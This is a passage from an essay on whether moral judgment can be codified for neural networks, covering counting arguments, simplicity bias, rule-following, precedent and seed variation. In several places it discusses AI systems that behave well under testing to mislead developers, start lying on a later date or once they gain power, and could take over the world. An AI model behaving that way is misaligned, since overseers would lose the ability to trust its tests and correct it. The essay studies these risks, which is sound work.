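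However, a tester who knows where the line is can do much better. Testing the single input 0.05 settles every case except a threshold of exactly 0.05. This works because the tester knows that the system's behavior depends only on a single threshold. The general theorem excludes such knowledge by assuming that, for any finite set of tests, two possible systems pass the same tests but differ in alignment. This is a formal version of Goodman's situation. So the theorem rules out a perfect checking procedure, but it leaves open how likely a system that passed its tests is to be misaligned.

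Agarwal also requires an exact mathematical definition of alignment. To certify moral verdicts, a developer would need a formal standard of right and wrong to check them against. If McDowell is right that nobody can write one, certification fails before the theorem applies.

### Counting needs weights

Arvan needs more than a large number of misaligned functions to show that a well-tested model is probably misaligned. Suppose a model either tells the truth forever or starts lying on day 1, or day 2, or day 3, and so on. There is one truthful function and infinitely many lying ones. They cannot all have the same positive probability, because the total would be infinite, so we have to weight them unequally.

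We might give the truthful function a probability of 1/2, lying from day 1 a probability of 1/4, lying from day 2 a probability of 1/8, and so on. After ten honest days, the first ten lying functions are out, and the probability of the truthful one is

1/(1 + 2⁻¹⁰) ≈ 0.999.

Infinitely many lying functions remain, but their total probability is about 0.001. If we instead assign most of the probability to functions that start lying when the model gains power, we learn almost nothing from ten honest days without power. We can't determine how to weight the functions by counting them.

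A blog post, *counting arguments in ai safety* (2026), makes the point with Bertrand's paradox. Suppose an equilateral triangle has its corners on a circle, and you draw a straight line across the circle at random. The probability that the line is longer than a side of the triangle is undefined until you specify how the line is drawn. If you join two random points on the circle, it is 1/3. If you pick a random point along a radius and draw the line through it at right angles to the radius, it is 1/2. If you pick the line's midpoint at random inside the circle, it is 1/4.

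Training a network favors some functions over others, unlike picking one at random. Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, show this with a network that learned to add numbers of up to four digits after training on 992 of the 100 million possible problems. The number of functions that fit those 992 answers has more than 430 million digits. The share of these functions that get even half of the other problems right is too small for standard high-precision software to compute, yet such networks do generalize to new problems.

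Networks can represent the bad functions. Belrose and Pope describe work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training data and badly on other data. These networks fitted the training set almost perfectly but got less than 53% of the test cases right, where guessing would give 50%. Ordinary training on the same data reached 98.5%. The bad solutions were often close to the good one, but ordinary training did not reach them.

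Belrose and Pope were arguing against the fear that training will produce AI systems that behave well only in order to pursue other goals later. They put the chance of this arising spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less, but their examples do not support so low a number. The examples show that one cannot infer bad generalization from the number of bad functions. However, a network's success at adding on new problems from the same source is little evidence of what a model would do with power. Several comments on the essay also point out that a counting argument can be repaired by weighting each function by how strongly training favours it, which makes the argument depend on what training favours.

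### The bias towards simple functions

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025), in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, measured these weights in a system small enough to make this possible. Their networks took seven yes-or-no values as input and gave a yes-or-no output, which allows 2⁷ = 128 possible inputs and 2¹²⁸ (about 3 × 10³⁸) functions. They trained the networks on 64 of the inputs and tested them on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit such a training set perfectly, and a learner that picked one of these with equal probability did no better than guessing on the test. The trained networks did much better, provided the function they had to learn was simple.

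To find out which functions the networks were likely to compute before training, the researchers set the weights at random many times and recorded the function each network computed. They measured a function's complexity, *K*, by how well the list of its 128 outputs compresses. A list of 128 zeros compresses to almost nothing, while a patternless list hardly compresses. A function's probability fell roughly as 2⁻ᴷ, but the number of functions with complexity *K* grows as 2ᴷ, so the network was about equally likely to compute a function at each level of complexity.

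A slightly weaker bias would upset this balance. If the probability fell only as 2^(−0.9*K*), the functions of complexity 100 would together be 256 times as likely as those of complexity 20. Mingard and colleagues weakened the bias in one type of network by starting it with larger random weights. These networks still favoured the simplest functions over the average function by a factor of about 10²⁵, but they generalized significantly worse on simple targets. This is good evidence that the bias matters, because the researchers changed its strength while keeping the training data and network layout the same.

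Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, gives a more general account. A learner can have an enormously flexible set of functions to choose from and still generalize well, as long as it has a soft preference for simpler functions that fit the data. Wilson argues that this is not peculiar to neural networks and that long-standing theory explains it, including bounds for countable sets of functions. In the standard version of such a bound, each function *f* gets a weight P(*f*) before anyone sees the data, and the weights add up to at most 1. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, every function satisfies

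true error ≤ training error + √[(ln(1/P(*f*)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2*n*],

where *n* is the number of training examples. The number of rival functions appears nowhere in this formula. If P(*f*) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, *n* is 100,000 and δ is 0.01, the true error exceeds the training error by at most about 6 percentage points.

Like Harman and Kulkarni's guarantee, though, the bound covers only new cases from the same source as the old ones. A function that tells the truth and one that lies from 2036 onwards both have low error on cases from before 2036. But a preference for simplicity counts against the second function, at least if the network needs extra machinery to represent the date and the change of behaviour. This gives us a reason to think the grue-like rivals improbable, which the evidence alone could not.

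The experiments have limits. Mingard and colleagues saw a similar pattern in networks that classify images, but those networks were too large for the full calculation, and they think large language models probably also depend on biases that come from the optimizer. A bias towards simplicity does not remove the influence of the seed, since their 1,000 training runs on a single target produced many different functions. When the target was very complex, the bias helped little and the networks did poorly.

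### When the simplest function is the wrong one

That last result matters for morality, which may be a very complex target. In the borrowed book example, "return it to the lender" is simpler than "return it to the rightful owner, unless she has asked you not to". If both rules fit the training data, a simplicity bias favours the first, which is wrong. Mingard and colleagues found that the function their strongly biased networks learned most often was typically simpler than the target. A simplicity bias can therefore make a network more likely to learn a crude moral rule, even though it makes the network less likely to start lying on an arbitrary date.

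*A too-good-to-be-true prior to reduce shortcut reliance* (2023) treats simplicity as a warning sign. If a problem has resisted engineers for decades, a simple solution that does well on held-out data probably relies on superficial features. The paper proposes first training a deliberately limited network and using it to detect such shortcuts.

A comment on Belrose and Pope's essay describes an experiment in which Langosco and colleagues trained a system to collect a coin in a video game where the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. The training data fit both going right and getting the coin, and the system learned to go right, which was the simpler function. Moving the coin to random positions in just a couple of percent of the training episodes was enough to fix this. With moral training, developers may not know which features of the data they need to vary.

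It may not be enough for the data to single out the right function. Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025), in *You Are What You Eat*, compare two solutions, a simple one that is misaligned and a complex one that is aligned and fits the data slightly better. In the theory they use, which describes an ideal form of statistical learning, the simple solution wins as long as

*n* / ln *n* < (difference in complexity) / (difference in loss),

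where *n* is again the number of examples. If the complexities differ by 10 and the average losses by 0.001, the simple solution wins until there are about 117,000 examples. A developer could supply a full and accurate set of moral labels and still get a simplified version of what they specify, because exceptions that matter in few cases add little to the loss.

This is a theoretical possibility, and nobody has shown it with moral data. The formula is an approximation for large *n*, and ordinary training need not behave like the ideal learner. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite one experiment in which it did behave similarly. On a simple statistical task, networks first approached a simpler solution that generalized, then settled on a more complex one that memorized. So a developer sometimes wants the simpler solution, depending on the task.

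### McDowell's lesson from rule-following

In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell discusses Wittgenstein's example of a pupil who learns to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. We are confident that after 1,000 the pupil will write 1,002. People tend to explain this by imagining that the pupil has grasped a rule that works like rails, with the correct continuation already laid out along them. But our only evidence for the rails is the pupil's behaviour so far, which also fits a pupil who will write 1,004 after 1,000. Even if the pupil recites the formula "add 2", we still have to know how they will apply it.

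McDowell, following Stanley Cavell, thinks our confidence rests on the form of life that teacher and pupil share, including a sense of what is similar to what and what is worth noticing. He thinks it never rested on the rails. This can be dizzying, because it seems that only our shared reactions keep us on course. His cure is to stop looking for a standpoint outside our practices from which to prove that we are going on correctly.

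McDowell uses this argument to answer the objection that a moral judge could not be consistent without following a rule. If the formula we have in arithmetic is not what makes us agree, the lack of one in ethics is no special reason to doubt that moral judges can be consistent. So the uncodifiability thesis is not moral scepticism, which denies that there is a correct way to go on. McDowell holds that there often is one and that competent people can see it.

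McDowell also rejects Kripke's answer to the sceptic. Kripke's Wittgenstein accepts that no fact about a person determines what they mean, and explains talk of correctness by the community's practice of checking and correcting its members. In a 1984 paper on rule-following, McDowell objects that this excludes a possibility we need, that the whole community is mistaken. That possibility is especially important in ethics, where whole societies have agreed on cruel customs. He thinks the puzzle arises only if we assume that understanding a rule always means interpreting it, since any interpretation will then need another. In his view, someone brought up in a practice can understand the rule without interpreting it.

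### A learner outside the practice

McDowell's reply to the sceptic is hard to apply to a neural network. He reminds us that we already take part in the practice and need no proof from outside it. A developer who wonders whether a network will treat the next case as we would is looking at the network from outside, and has to rely on evidence. McDowell's reply provides none, because it assumes a shared background that the network may lack. One can therefore accept the uncodifiability thesis and trust people's judgment while doubting a network's, even if both have given the same answers so far.

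A language model is partly inside the practice, though, because it has learned from so much human writing. *Machines of Meaning* (2024) traces the norms of language to its social function and treats rules as models of the regularities in what people do. On that account, a learner that picked up enough of those regularities would have learned much of what there is to learn. Language models use words such as "and" with ease, which is some evidence that they apply many of our concepts to new cases roughly as we do.

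Barman and colleagues point to a remaining difference, which is that other people keep correcting a speaker, while a model taking a test faces only a fixed set of cases and judgments. Developers can narrow this difference by collecting complaints and retraining, but each correction only adds more finite evidence. A child who hears that the stolen book should go to the library will usually see that the theft is what matters, because the child and the parent find the same things salient. A network that receives the same correction could learn something about theft, about libraries or about that one book, depending on its inductive bias.

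## The view that inductive bias plays the part of human judgment

A child's upbringing also covers only finitely many cases, so the child needs some way to generalize from the stolen book to situations that no parent mentioned. In a network, inductive bias guides this generalization. Perhaps human judgment is simply an inductive bias that works well. If so, a network with a suitable bias would also have judgment, even though nobody had codified morality for it.

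### The case for the analogy

McDowell supports his account of judgment with a passage from the American philosopher Stanley Cavell, which Graff (2024) quotes in an article on artificial moral agents. Cavell says that people who use words in the same way share "routes of interest and feeling, modes of response, senses of humor and of significance", and tend to agree about what is outrageous, what resembles what, and when a remark is a rebuke. He calls this a "whirl of organism". These shared responses are not moral rules, but people could not learn a moral lesson without them. In a later book, Cavell adds that a beginner must already be able to follow the teacher in some natural way, for example by looking where a finger points. Graff thinks that biology probably supplies some of these responses and that upbringing adds others, which later teaching can build on.

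This sense of which cases are alike is an inductive bias, and it leads a child to understand the lesson about the stolen book as a lesson about theft. Networks also acquire their biases in stages, first from the architecture and optimizer and then from pretraining, which changes how they generalize from the smaller set of examples in fine-tuning.

In *Rules*, the philosopher Paul Churchland describes a mechanism that would make the comparison even closer. He argues that moral knowledge is a skill, like playing basketball or the piano, and that the brain stores it in the strengths of the connections between neurons. Experience tunes these connections until a new situation activates a prototype built up from earlier ones. Suppose you are eight and see Johnny slip a banana out of the lunch bag next to Michael. You immediately see a theft and have expectations about how Michael will feel and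 what you might do. But Johnny may be taking back a banana that Michael stole from him. If so, you correct your mistake by switching to a prototype that fits better. Churchland thinks moral arguments are mostly attempts to get someone else to make such a switch.

Churchland gives the example of a relative, Aunt Betty, who lost all use of language after a stroke. She could no longer understand a stated rule, yet she still comforted crying children and divided the pastries fairly at lunch. This is an anecdote about one person who had used language for decades before her stroke, and her brain may have stored rules in a form other than sentences. But it suggests that people can exercise moral judgment without consulting a rule they could state. If so, McDowell's account of how someone can be consistent without a code might also apply to a trained network.

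Part of the analogy is trivially true, because every learner that generalizes has an inductive bias, even one that learns to return stolen books to thieves. The interesting claim is that human judgment is nothing more than a good inductive bias. To assess that claim, we need to know what human biases are like and whether people use anything else to judge a new case.

### How people infer the scope of a rule

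The philosopher Shaun Nichols and collaborators have studied human biases experimentally. In *Rational Learners and Moral Rules*, Nichols, Kumar and colleagues propose that people learn subtle moral distinctions through statistical reasoning of the kind that helps them learn words. Rival theories attribute these distinctions to emotion or an innate moral grammar. The proposal relies on the size principle, under which the narrowest hypothesis that fits the evidence is the most probable, other things being equal. Each further example that fits this hypothesis strengthens the case for it.

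May (2023), in *Review of Shaun Nichols's Rational Rules*, explains the principle with dice. A friend has dice with between six and ten sides, picks one at random and rolls it 12 times, and every roll comes up below six. Any of the dice could have produced these rolls, but the ten-sided one would have done so only by a remarkable coincidence. The chance of a roll below six is 5/6 on the six-sided die and 5/10 on the ten-sided die, so 12 such rolls favour the six-sided die by (5/3)¹², or about 460 to 1. If the friend has one die of each size, the probability that she picked the six-sided one is about 83%.

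Moral rules can have the same nested structure. Adults object when a child breaks a promise, but rarely when the child fails to stop someone else from breaking one. These objections fit both "don't break promises" and "keep promise-breaking to a minimum". The first rule covers fewer violations, so the size principle favours it. This could explain why people commonly distinguish between doing something bad and allowing it to happen.

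Partington, Nichols and Kushnir (2023), in *Rational learners and parochial norms*, tested the principle on 480 adults. Most participants saw an island with two invented groups, Hibbles and Glerks, and about a third of each group wore an item such as a ribbon. A video showed four ribbon wearers, all from one group, each identified as breaking a rule. Participants then judged whether a ribbon wearer from the other group was breaking it too. The rule might apply to everyone or only to the group in the examples. The researchers varied that group's share of the population.

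If a rule covers a fraction *s* of the population, the probability of drawing a particular set of *n* examples from the people it covers is proportional to (1/*s*)ⁿ. When the group makes up 20% of the island, four examples favour the narrow rule by 5⁴, or 625 to 1. An unbiased learner, who starts by treating the two rules as equally likely, should therefore almost never extend the rule to the other group.

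| Group's share of the island | Odds for the narrow rule from four examples | Unbiased learner extends the rule | Adults extended the rule | Starting odds for the wide rule that would explain the adults |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 625 to 1 | under 1% | 28% | about 240 to 1 |
| 50% | 16 to 1 | 6% | 39% | about 10 to 1 |
| 80% | 2.4 to 1 | 29% | 48% | about 2 to 1 |
| 100% | even | 50% | 70% | about 2 to 1 |

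Adults responded to the statistics in the predicted direction, but they extended the rule far more often than an unbiased learner would. Partington and colleagues conclude that people start out inclined towards rules that apply to everybody. They also point out that learners need some such inclination. If every logically possible rule began with the same probability, the size principle would favour a rule covering only the four individuals in the video, and nobody would generalize.

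The last column of the table, calculated from the earlier figures, suggests that the human bias is less regular than this. If all the adults had started with the same inclination and reasoned as the formula requires, the odds would be the same in every row. The fall from 240 to 2 means either that people start with different inclinations or that they give less weight to the size of the group than they should. The bias also varies with age. When the examples came from the 20% group, children aged five and six extended the rule 66% of the time, and children aged seven and eight did so 38% of the time.

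Some of these biases seem to be learned. After a single example of somebody breaking a rule by deliberately causing an outcome, people usually conclude that the rule forbids causing the outcome but not allowing it. Ayars and Nichols (2017), in *Moral empiricism and the bias for act-based rules*, taught some participants three rules that forbade both causing and allowing an outcome. These participants were then more likely to interpret a new rule in the same way. Ayars and Nichols suggest that people ordinarily expect rules to be about acts because most rules they have met are. Pretraining has a similar effect on networks.

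Another human default is to assume that an act is permissible unless there is a rule against it, which tends to settle a huge number of new cases. A child who has never been told whether humming on the stairs is allowed will assume that it is. Nichols, in *Rational rules*, offers a statistical account of how people could learn this principle too. A network that learns only from labelled acts may acquire a different default, or none that its developers could describe.

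This research explains how people work out which rules others hold, which is only part of moral judgment. As May observes, the evidence in these accounts is mostly what parents or society call a violation, and that is not necessarily a good guide to ethics. *Resource-rational contractualism* proposes instead that people handle unfamiliar cases by looking for agreements that would benefit everyone involved, as far as their time and mental effort allow. Someone with the stolen book would ask what the friend, the library and its other borrowers could all accept. If people do this, a fairly general principle guides their judgment in new cases, which supports generalism better than a bare sense of similarity would.

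### How much people differ on the same case

People in the island experiment often disagreed, although Cavell's shared responses should lead them to similar conclusions. Partington and colleagues also asked about a visitor to the island from a third group. When the examples came from the 80% group, people applied the rule only to that group in 43% of the usable answers, extended it to one of the two outsiders in 13%, and extended it to both in 44%. Two answers picked at random would therefore match only about 39% of the time, compared with 33% if people had chosen evenly among the three options. Everyone in this condition had seen the same proportions and number of examples.

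The experiment probably overstates how much people differ on real moral questions. The participants were online workers judging the hats and ribbons of imaginary creatures, so they could use little of what they knew about human life. Some may also have answered carelessly. Still, the experiment shows that people from broadly the same culture can generalize from the same few examples in opposite ways when nothing else guides them.

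Judges have much more to guide them, yet they too can disagree about a single case. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* cites *Dobbs*, the 2022 decision in which the US Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. The justices had the same facts, arguments and past decisions in front of them. The majority held that following precedent is normal but not an absolute command, and three dissenters accused it of abandoning the principle. The split shows that long training in a shared tradition does not guarantee the same verdict, though it is weak evidence of how often judges would disagree on ordinary cases, because courts at that level mostly hear hard ones.

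A defender of networks could fairly conclude that an arbitrary seed is no worse than the luck of which judge hears your case. But people already regard that luck as a defect, and legal systems use panels and appeals to limit it. The comparison does show that judgment does not require unanimity, since human beings have judgment and still disagree.

### Giving reasons and taking correction

Graff bases his objection to the analogy on what he calls moral sensitivity, a practical skill of recognizing which features of a situation matter morally and how. He thinks this skill is hard to codify partly because relationships are unique. Good friends respond to their particular history together, which no rule about friends in general could fully describe. Graff doubts that we could ever tell whether a network had learned this skill, even one that extracts its own features from raw data and so might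 seem well suited to learning it.

His example is a care robot whose patient must avoid gluten and sometimes forgets. The robot learns from examples to intervene when the patient orders bread. A person would see that the point is to protect the patient's health. The robot may instead have learned to react to anything shaped like bread. This makes no difference until gluten-free bread comes on the market and the robot stops the patient from buying it. Underspecification could easily produce this failure.

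People can learn the wrong lesson too, but Graff thinks we have ways of finding out. We ask for reasons, and we notice how somebody gives them. Cavell remarks that even an excellent excuse for breaking a promise may be unacceptable if your tone shows no awareness of what you did, or if you never tried to call the promise off beforehand. We also correct people by drawing on familiar examples or asking them to imagine being the other person, and their reaction shows whether they have understood. With a network, according to Graff, we can only add training cases and hope it learns the right lesson.

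Graff accepts that a network could in principle do the right thing as often as a good person, but he claims that we could not reliably predict that it would. His description suits a classifier that receives a situation and returns a number, but it is less accurate for current language models. A user can ask a language model why the book should go to the library, offer an analogy and get a revised answer, which may even include a statement that the model sees the point. These replies are weaker evidence than the same words from a friend, because a system that has learned from human writing can produce a suitable reason whether or not that reason influenced the verdict.

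Aunt Betty's case also casts doubt on the idea that judgment requires stating reasons. She could not give any, but her family still trusted her to be fair to the children. They could watch her face and gestures and compare them with decades of shared life, which is much the kind of evidence Cavell has in mind. So a good judge need not state reasons, but other people need some evidence of what the judge is responding to. For a network, that evidence could come from experiments that change one feature of a case at a time, such as baking the robot a loaf without gluten.

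A more serious difference is that people revise their moral views. May describes the rapid change in American attitudes towards gay people, which polls found across age groups, ethnicities and religious denominations. Many people discovered that a child or friend they already loved was gay, and they could not reconcile their respect for that person with their general disapproval of gay people. They noticed that two of their own views conflicted and gave one up, which May argues looks quite unlike inferring a rule from a sample of violations. Consistency alone did not determine which one they gave up, since they could have withdrawn their respect instead.

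A language model can do something similar within a conversation when a user points out a conflict between two of its verdicts. But its weights ordinarily stay the same, so another user may still get the old verdict. A developer could collect such conflicts and retrain the model on the revised answers and the reasons for them. The ability to revise would then belong to a larger system that includes the developer, and an inductive bias is only one component of that system.

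### Practical wisdom

The objection in Groff and Symons's *Is AI Capable of Aristotelian Full Moral Virtue?* concerns what Aristotle called *phronesis*, usually translated as practical wisdom. It is the ability to work out what to do in a particular situation, including when to break a rule. Aristotle distinguished it from having good habits and reactions, which he called natural virtue. Groff and Symons grant for the sake of argument that a machine could behave as if it had natural virtue. They compare such a machine to a nice teenager, who means well and usually acts well but lacks the judgment of a wise adult.

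Groff and Symons think the difference becomes clear when values of different kinds conflict. Suppose you have promised to water a colleague's geraniums every day, and then get the chance to spend a night away to hear a band you have wanted to see all your life. A teenager might insist that you keep your promise. Groff and Symons think a wise adult might forgive you for going, and would also know when a similar excuse was not good enough. They doubt that a machine could learn this distinction. If it learned respect for persons from one set of examples and fairness from another, it would need a third set to learn which matters more in which case, and might then need a way to rank that lesson against others.

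But a learner does not need a separate lesson for each ranking, because a single function can respond to several considerations together. In Guarini's small network, for example, killing outweighed freedom from a burden although nobody had supplied a ranking of the two. If weighing considerations required an endless series of lessons, people could not learn it from a finite upbringing either. Perhaps practical wisdom lets people weigh considerations without further lessons, but then it is unclear why a trained disposition could not do the same in a machine.

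Groff and Symons also define practical wisdom as a power that nobody can turn into a program. This definition rules out any program having practical wisdom, but it doesn't establish that people have it. If Churchland is right about the brain, human judgment consists of trained connections whose workings a sufficiently detailed program could in principle copy. Groff and Symons recognize that their position requires a metaphysics in which some powers do not reduce to regular sequences of events. A reader who rejects that metaphysics can still admire wise people while denying that they have such a power.

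Groff and Symons's description of what machines can do is out of date. They discuss early ChatGPT and Sparrow, a DeepMind chatbot that was trained on 19 rules and could not adjudicate when they conflicted. Current language models readily weigh a promise against a rare opportunity, and some developers now give them written guidance about how to balance values. Groff and Symons also object that machines cannot criticize the principles behind their training, but a current model will produce such criticisms on request. Only their demand that the weighting not be arbitrary still applies. A model can argue well that the concert matters more than the geraniums, but another run of the same training procedure would have produced a model that argued just as well for staying at home.

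### Owning a verdict

We usually hold people responsible for their judgments, even if they never chose the dispositions behind them. A judge has to defend a ruling, and a friend who gives you bad advice may owe you an apology. But a network's inductive bias may exist only because a programmer chose whatever made training faster or the code simpler. It seems strange to treat the network's output about stolen books as anyone's considered view.

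But people's dispositions also have causes that nobody chose for moral reasons. You did not choose your genes, your parents or when you were born, and your parents did not choose most of what they passed on to you. If Ayars and Nichols are right, even your readiness to excuse people who merely allow harm may depend on which rules you happened to learn first. So if an arbitrary origin disqualified a disposition from counting as judgment, human dispositions would not count either.

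The psychologist Cecilia Heyes's account of human development complicates this reply. She argues that parents, teachers, politicians and lawyers not only pass on rules but also, through their actions, create in each new generation the mental processes that can grasp rules. On this view, people bear some responsibility for how the next generation judges, though no one designs the outcome. Developers are in a similar position but have more control, since they can test a model before releasing it and retrain it, so they have less excuse for leaving a bias in place once they have found it.

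Ownership therefore depends more on who answers for a verdict than on whether the verdict is right. Graff similarly distinguishes full moral agents, who may need intentions or sentience, from systems that reliably do the right thing. A company can answer for a network's verdicts without supposing that the network owns them, but to do so properly it must be able to find out why the network produced a verdict, or at least what verdicts it produces in similar cases.

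People also share many of their biases with those who assess their verdicts, which makes human mistakes easier to anticipate. We know that people tend to favour their friends and their own interests, so we do not let judges hear cases about their own families. But networks can fail in ways that nobody thinks to check for. Graff mentions an image classifier that correctly identified a panda, then labelled it a gibbon after researchers made changes too slight to matter to a human viewer. A moral classifier might have equally strange weaknesses.

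Shared biases make people's judgments predictable without making them right. If almost everyone in a society has the same prejudice, its judges will agree with one another and with the public, and nobody will notice the error. A network with somewhat different biases could in principle expose such errors, although it may have learned the same prejudice from that society's writing.

### The comparison with precedent

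In common-law countries such as England and the United States, judges face a public version of the same problem. Past decisions guide a court in a new case, but several ways of extending them may fit equally well. Caputo gives the example of *McLoughlin v O'Brian*, an English case from the 1980s. A mother sought damages for the shock of seeing her injured family in hospital after a road accident she had not witnessed. Earlier courts had compensated people who were at the scene. Those decisions could support a rule limited to people at the scene, or a wider one covering any close relative whose suffering was foreseeable. The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin used the case to show that several interpretations can fit the same precedents.

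Caputo compares precedent with a model's training data because both guide decisions about new cases without fully determining them. When precedent runs out, a judge chooses among the remaining possibilities by appealing to considerations such as justice, policy or principle. A network's inductive bias also selects among the possibilities, but the judge gives reasons, and later courts use both the decision and the reasons in similar cases. If a court allows the mother's claim because her shock was foreseeable, the next court learns that foreseeability mattered, which an award of damages alone would not show.

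The decision also constrains judges who had no part in it. Lower courts must generally follow a higher court, and a court usually follows its own past rulings even if its current members would have decided differently. As decisions accumulate, this reduces the influence of each judge's personal biases. Suppose judges are evenly split over whether relatives who arrive later should receive damages. If they decided independently, two similar claimants would get different results half the time. Once a higher court has ruled, lower courts will mostly treat such claimants alike, even if the ruling could have gone either way.

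An ordinary language model has nothing like this. Its verdict on one stolen book does not bind its verdict on another, or the verdicts of the model's next version. Developers could build a closer equivalent by storing verdicts on difficult cases, with reasons, and requiring the model to follow them or explain why a new case differs. Caputo reports that some alignment researchers are already experimenting with collections of cases.

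Precedent leaves the law incomplete. Later judges still have to decide whether a new case is relevantly similar to an old one, and a court can overrule its own earlier decisions, as the Supreme Court did in *Dobbs*. Precedent can also entrench a mistake, because the first court to face a question may answer it badly and bind later courts. Even so, the comparison suggests that the most important safeguard may lie outside the individual judge's reasoning. We can tolerate a good deal of unexplained intuition in how a judge reaches a decision if the judge has to defend it in public and other courts can correct it.

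### An alien bias that may be good enough

A network's bias might be quite unlike ours and still work well enough. Joe Carlsmith, who later helped write Claude's constitution, defends a version of this possibility in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?*, a reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. They argue that current training methods give AI systems a tangle of strange drives, and that a superintelligent system with such drives would take over the world. Carlsmith accepts that the drives may well be strange but denies that this alone makes disaster likely.

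Carlsmith compares such a system with an image classifier that recognizes cats in an inhuman way. Carefully altered pictures that would not fool a person can fool the classifier, but it may still be right about nearly all the new photographs that people actually show it. He then imagines an AI that cares about "schmonesty", a concept that matches honesty throughout training but differs from it elsewhere. For example, schmonesty might permit false statements about numbers too large for anyone to check. The system would not be honest in our sense, but in every situation that matters it might still refuse to deceive anyone. People's concepts also differ from one another. Bob and Sally may disagree about whether some far-fetched act would be dishonest, and you could still reasonably trust both of them with your money.

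How closely the concepts need to match depends on what the system does with them. Carlsmith suspects that a classifier can recognize new pictures of cats with a rougher concept than it would need to produce the most cat-like image possible, because an extreme search tends to find cases where the concept is wrong. Likewise, a system that uses schmonesty to rule out certain actions may be safer than one that reshapes the world to maximize schmonesty. Carlsmith presents this as an intuition and would like to see more rigorous arguments about it.

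His standard is also lower than the one a moral judge has to meet. He mainly wants AI systems to follow instructions and to reject opportunities to seize power, so a strange mistake is tolerable if it is not catastrophic. Giving the stolen book to the friend would easily meet that standard, but the library would still have lost its book. Deciding how many such errors are acceptable in everyday moral verdicts, and which kinds are worst, requires moral judgment.

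Carlsmith acknowledges that strange motivations are harder to predict, and that a system that behaves well without power may behave differently once it has some. He calls the prospect of relying on alien minds "extremely scary", and he wants researchers to use early systems to find a better approach before anyone builds superintelligence. He also worries that a system, unlike a cat classifier, might behave well under testing to mislead its developers.

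Graff and Carlsmith disagree most sharply about how much a system's past success shows about its moral competence. Graff thinks that statistical success cannot establish moral competence without signs of shared understanding, partly because new technology keeps producing situations that no training set covered. Carlsmith, responding to a similar pessimism, argues that if we learn from cases in which AI systems generalize badly, we should also learn from the many cases in which they generalize well. That seems right, provided the successes include cases that differ from the training data in morally important ways. A robot's success in identifying a thousand ordinary loaves is almost no evidence of how it will classify gluten-free bread. Carlsmith recommends training systems on one range of cases and testing them on others. Developers could run such tests on several networks to see whether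 their inductive biases lead to the same verdicts.

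## How far current models diverge on new moral cases

Comparing similarly trained models on the same new cases would settle part of the dispute about codifying morality. If the models disagree, the training procedure leaves some moral verdicts to chance. If they agree, large-scale pretraining may have given them a shared bias that nobody specified.

Suppose one user is told that the stolen book should go to the library, and another is told that it should go to the friend. They may have asked two companies' models, trained with different recipes, or two models trained with the same recipe but different random seeds, or the same model in different words. Only a disagreement between models that differ just in their seeds shows that the recipe is underspecified. Researchers know a good deal about the effects of recipes and wording, but much less about the effects of seeds.

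### Repeating pretraining with new seeds

Few teams repeat pretraining, because it is expensive. An early exception was MultiBERTs, a set of 25 versions of BERT that differ only in their random seeds. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) does the same for models that generate text. It covers ten training runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million weights, all on the same collection of text.

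Models of the same size were about equally accurate on school science questions, apart from two runs in which training had become unstable. But their individual answers often differed. The team measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for matches that would happen by luck:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Kappa settled at about 0.5. If two models would match 25% of the time by chance, as on questions with four options, a kappa of 0.5 means they match 62.5% of the time and disagree on more than a third of the questions, despite having nearly the same score. But models this small get many answers wrong, so they have more room to disagree than current models do.

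Whether larger models agree more therefore matters. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of models trained from five of the ten seeds. Early in training the models became more alike, because they had learned only how common each word is. They then diverged as they began to use context, even though each was getting better at prediction. After that the larger models slowly became more alike again, while the smallest ended about as far apart as they had started.

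This gives some support to the idea that models converge with scale, but the convergence was uneven. Models agreed well on common words and on grammatical words such as "the". On rare words they ended training further apart than they began, and they also differed more on nouns, verbs and adjectives. A new moral case is rare by definition, and the verdict usually depends on its nouns and verbs, so the average may overstate how much models would converge on such cases. The largest model in the study was tiny by current standards, and nobody knows whether the gap on rare words closes at greater scale.

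The seed also matters in fine-tuning. *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds* (2025) reports accuracy on one standard language task that varied across five seeds with a standard deviation of more than four percentage points. But studies that change only the fine-tuning seed may miss most of the variation. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) compared which harmful requests small models refused. The refusal patterns correlated at 0.98 between models that shared a pretraining run, 0.81 between separate runs on the same data, and 0.78 between runs on different data. McCoy and colleagues had suspected something similar when they varied only the fine-tuning of BERT.

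Deciding whether to refuse a request is fairly close to giving a moral verdict, so this is the most relevant result so far. It suggests that a company could repeat its moral training many times on one pretrained model, find that the resulting models agree almost perfectly, and wrongly conclude that its recipe determines the answers.

### The missing experiment

No published study appears to have compared moral verdicts across training seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), which varies the fine-tuning seed to study cognitive biases in language models, notes that even comparisons across fine-tuning seeds are rare because of their cost. Van der Wal and colleagues mention ten models, each with seven billion weights, that another team trained with different seeds, but that team has not released them, so outsiders cannot test them.

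Chang and colleagues' design would suit the experiment well. They trained 150 models, using 25 collections of pretraining data, three pretraining seeds for each collection, and two seeds for the later safety training. Researchers could replace the safety training with moral training and then ask every model about two groups of cases, one from the same source as the moral training data and one made up of new cases. If the pretraining data were open, they could search it to check that it contains nothing similar to the new cases.

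Researchers would need to ask each question many times, because language models usually choose their words partly at random. Two models that each call an act wrong in 90% of their answers will still disagree 18% of the time (2 × 0.9 × 0.1). If one model calls the act wrong 90% of the time and the other only 10%, they will disagree 82% of the time. Only disagreement beyond the rate at which each model disagrees with itself counts as an effect of the seed. The researchers would also have to word each case in several ways, or they might mistake an odd reaction to one phrase for a moral difference.

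The key result is how much more, if at all, models trained with different seeds disagree on new cases than on familiar ones. Little or no increase would favour the view that different learners pick up the same pattern from the examples. A large increase would mean that the training recipe without its seed does not amount to a moral code.

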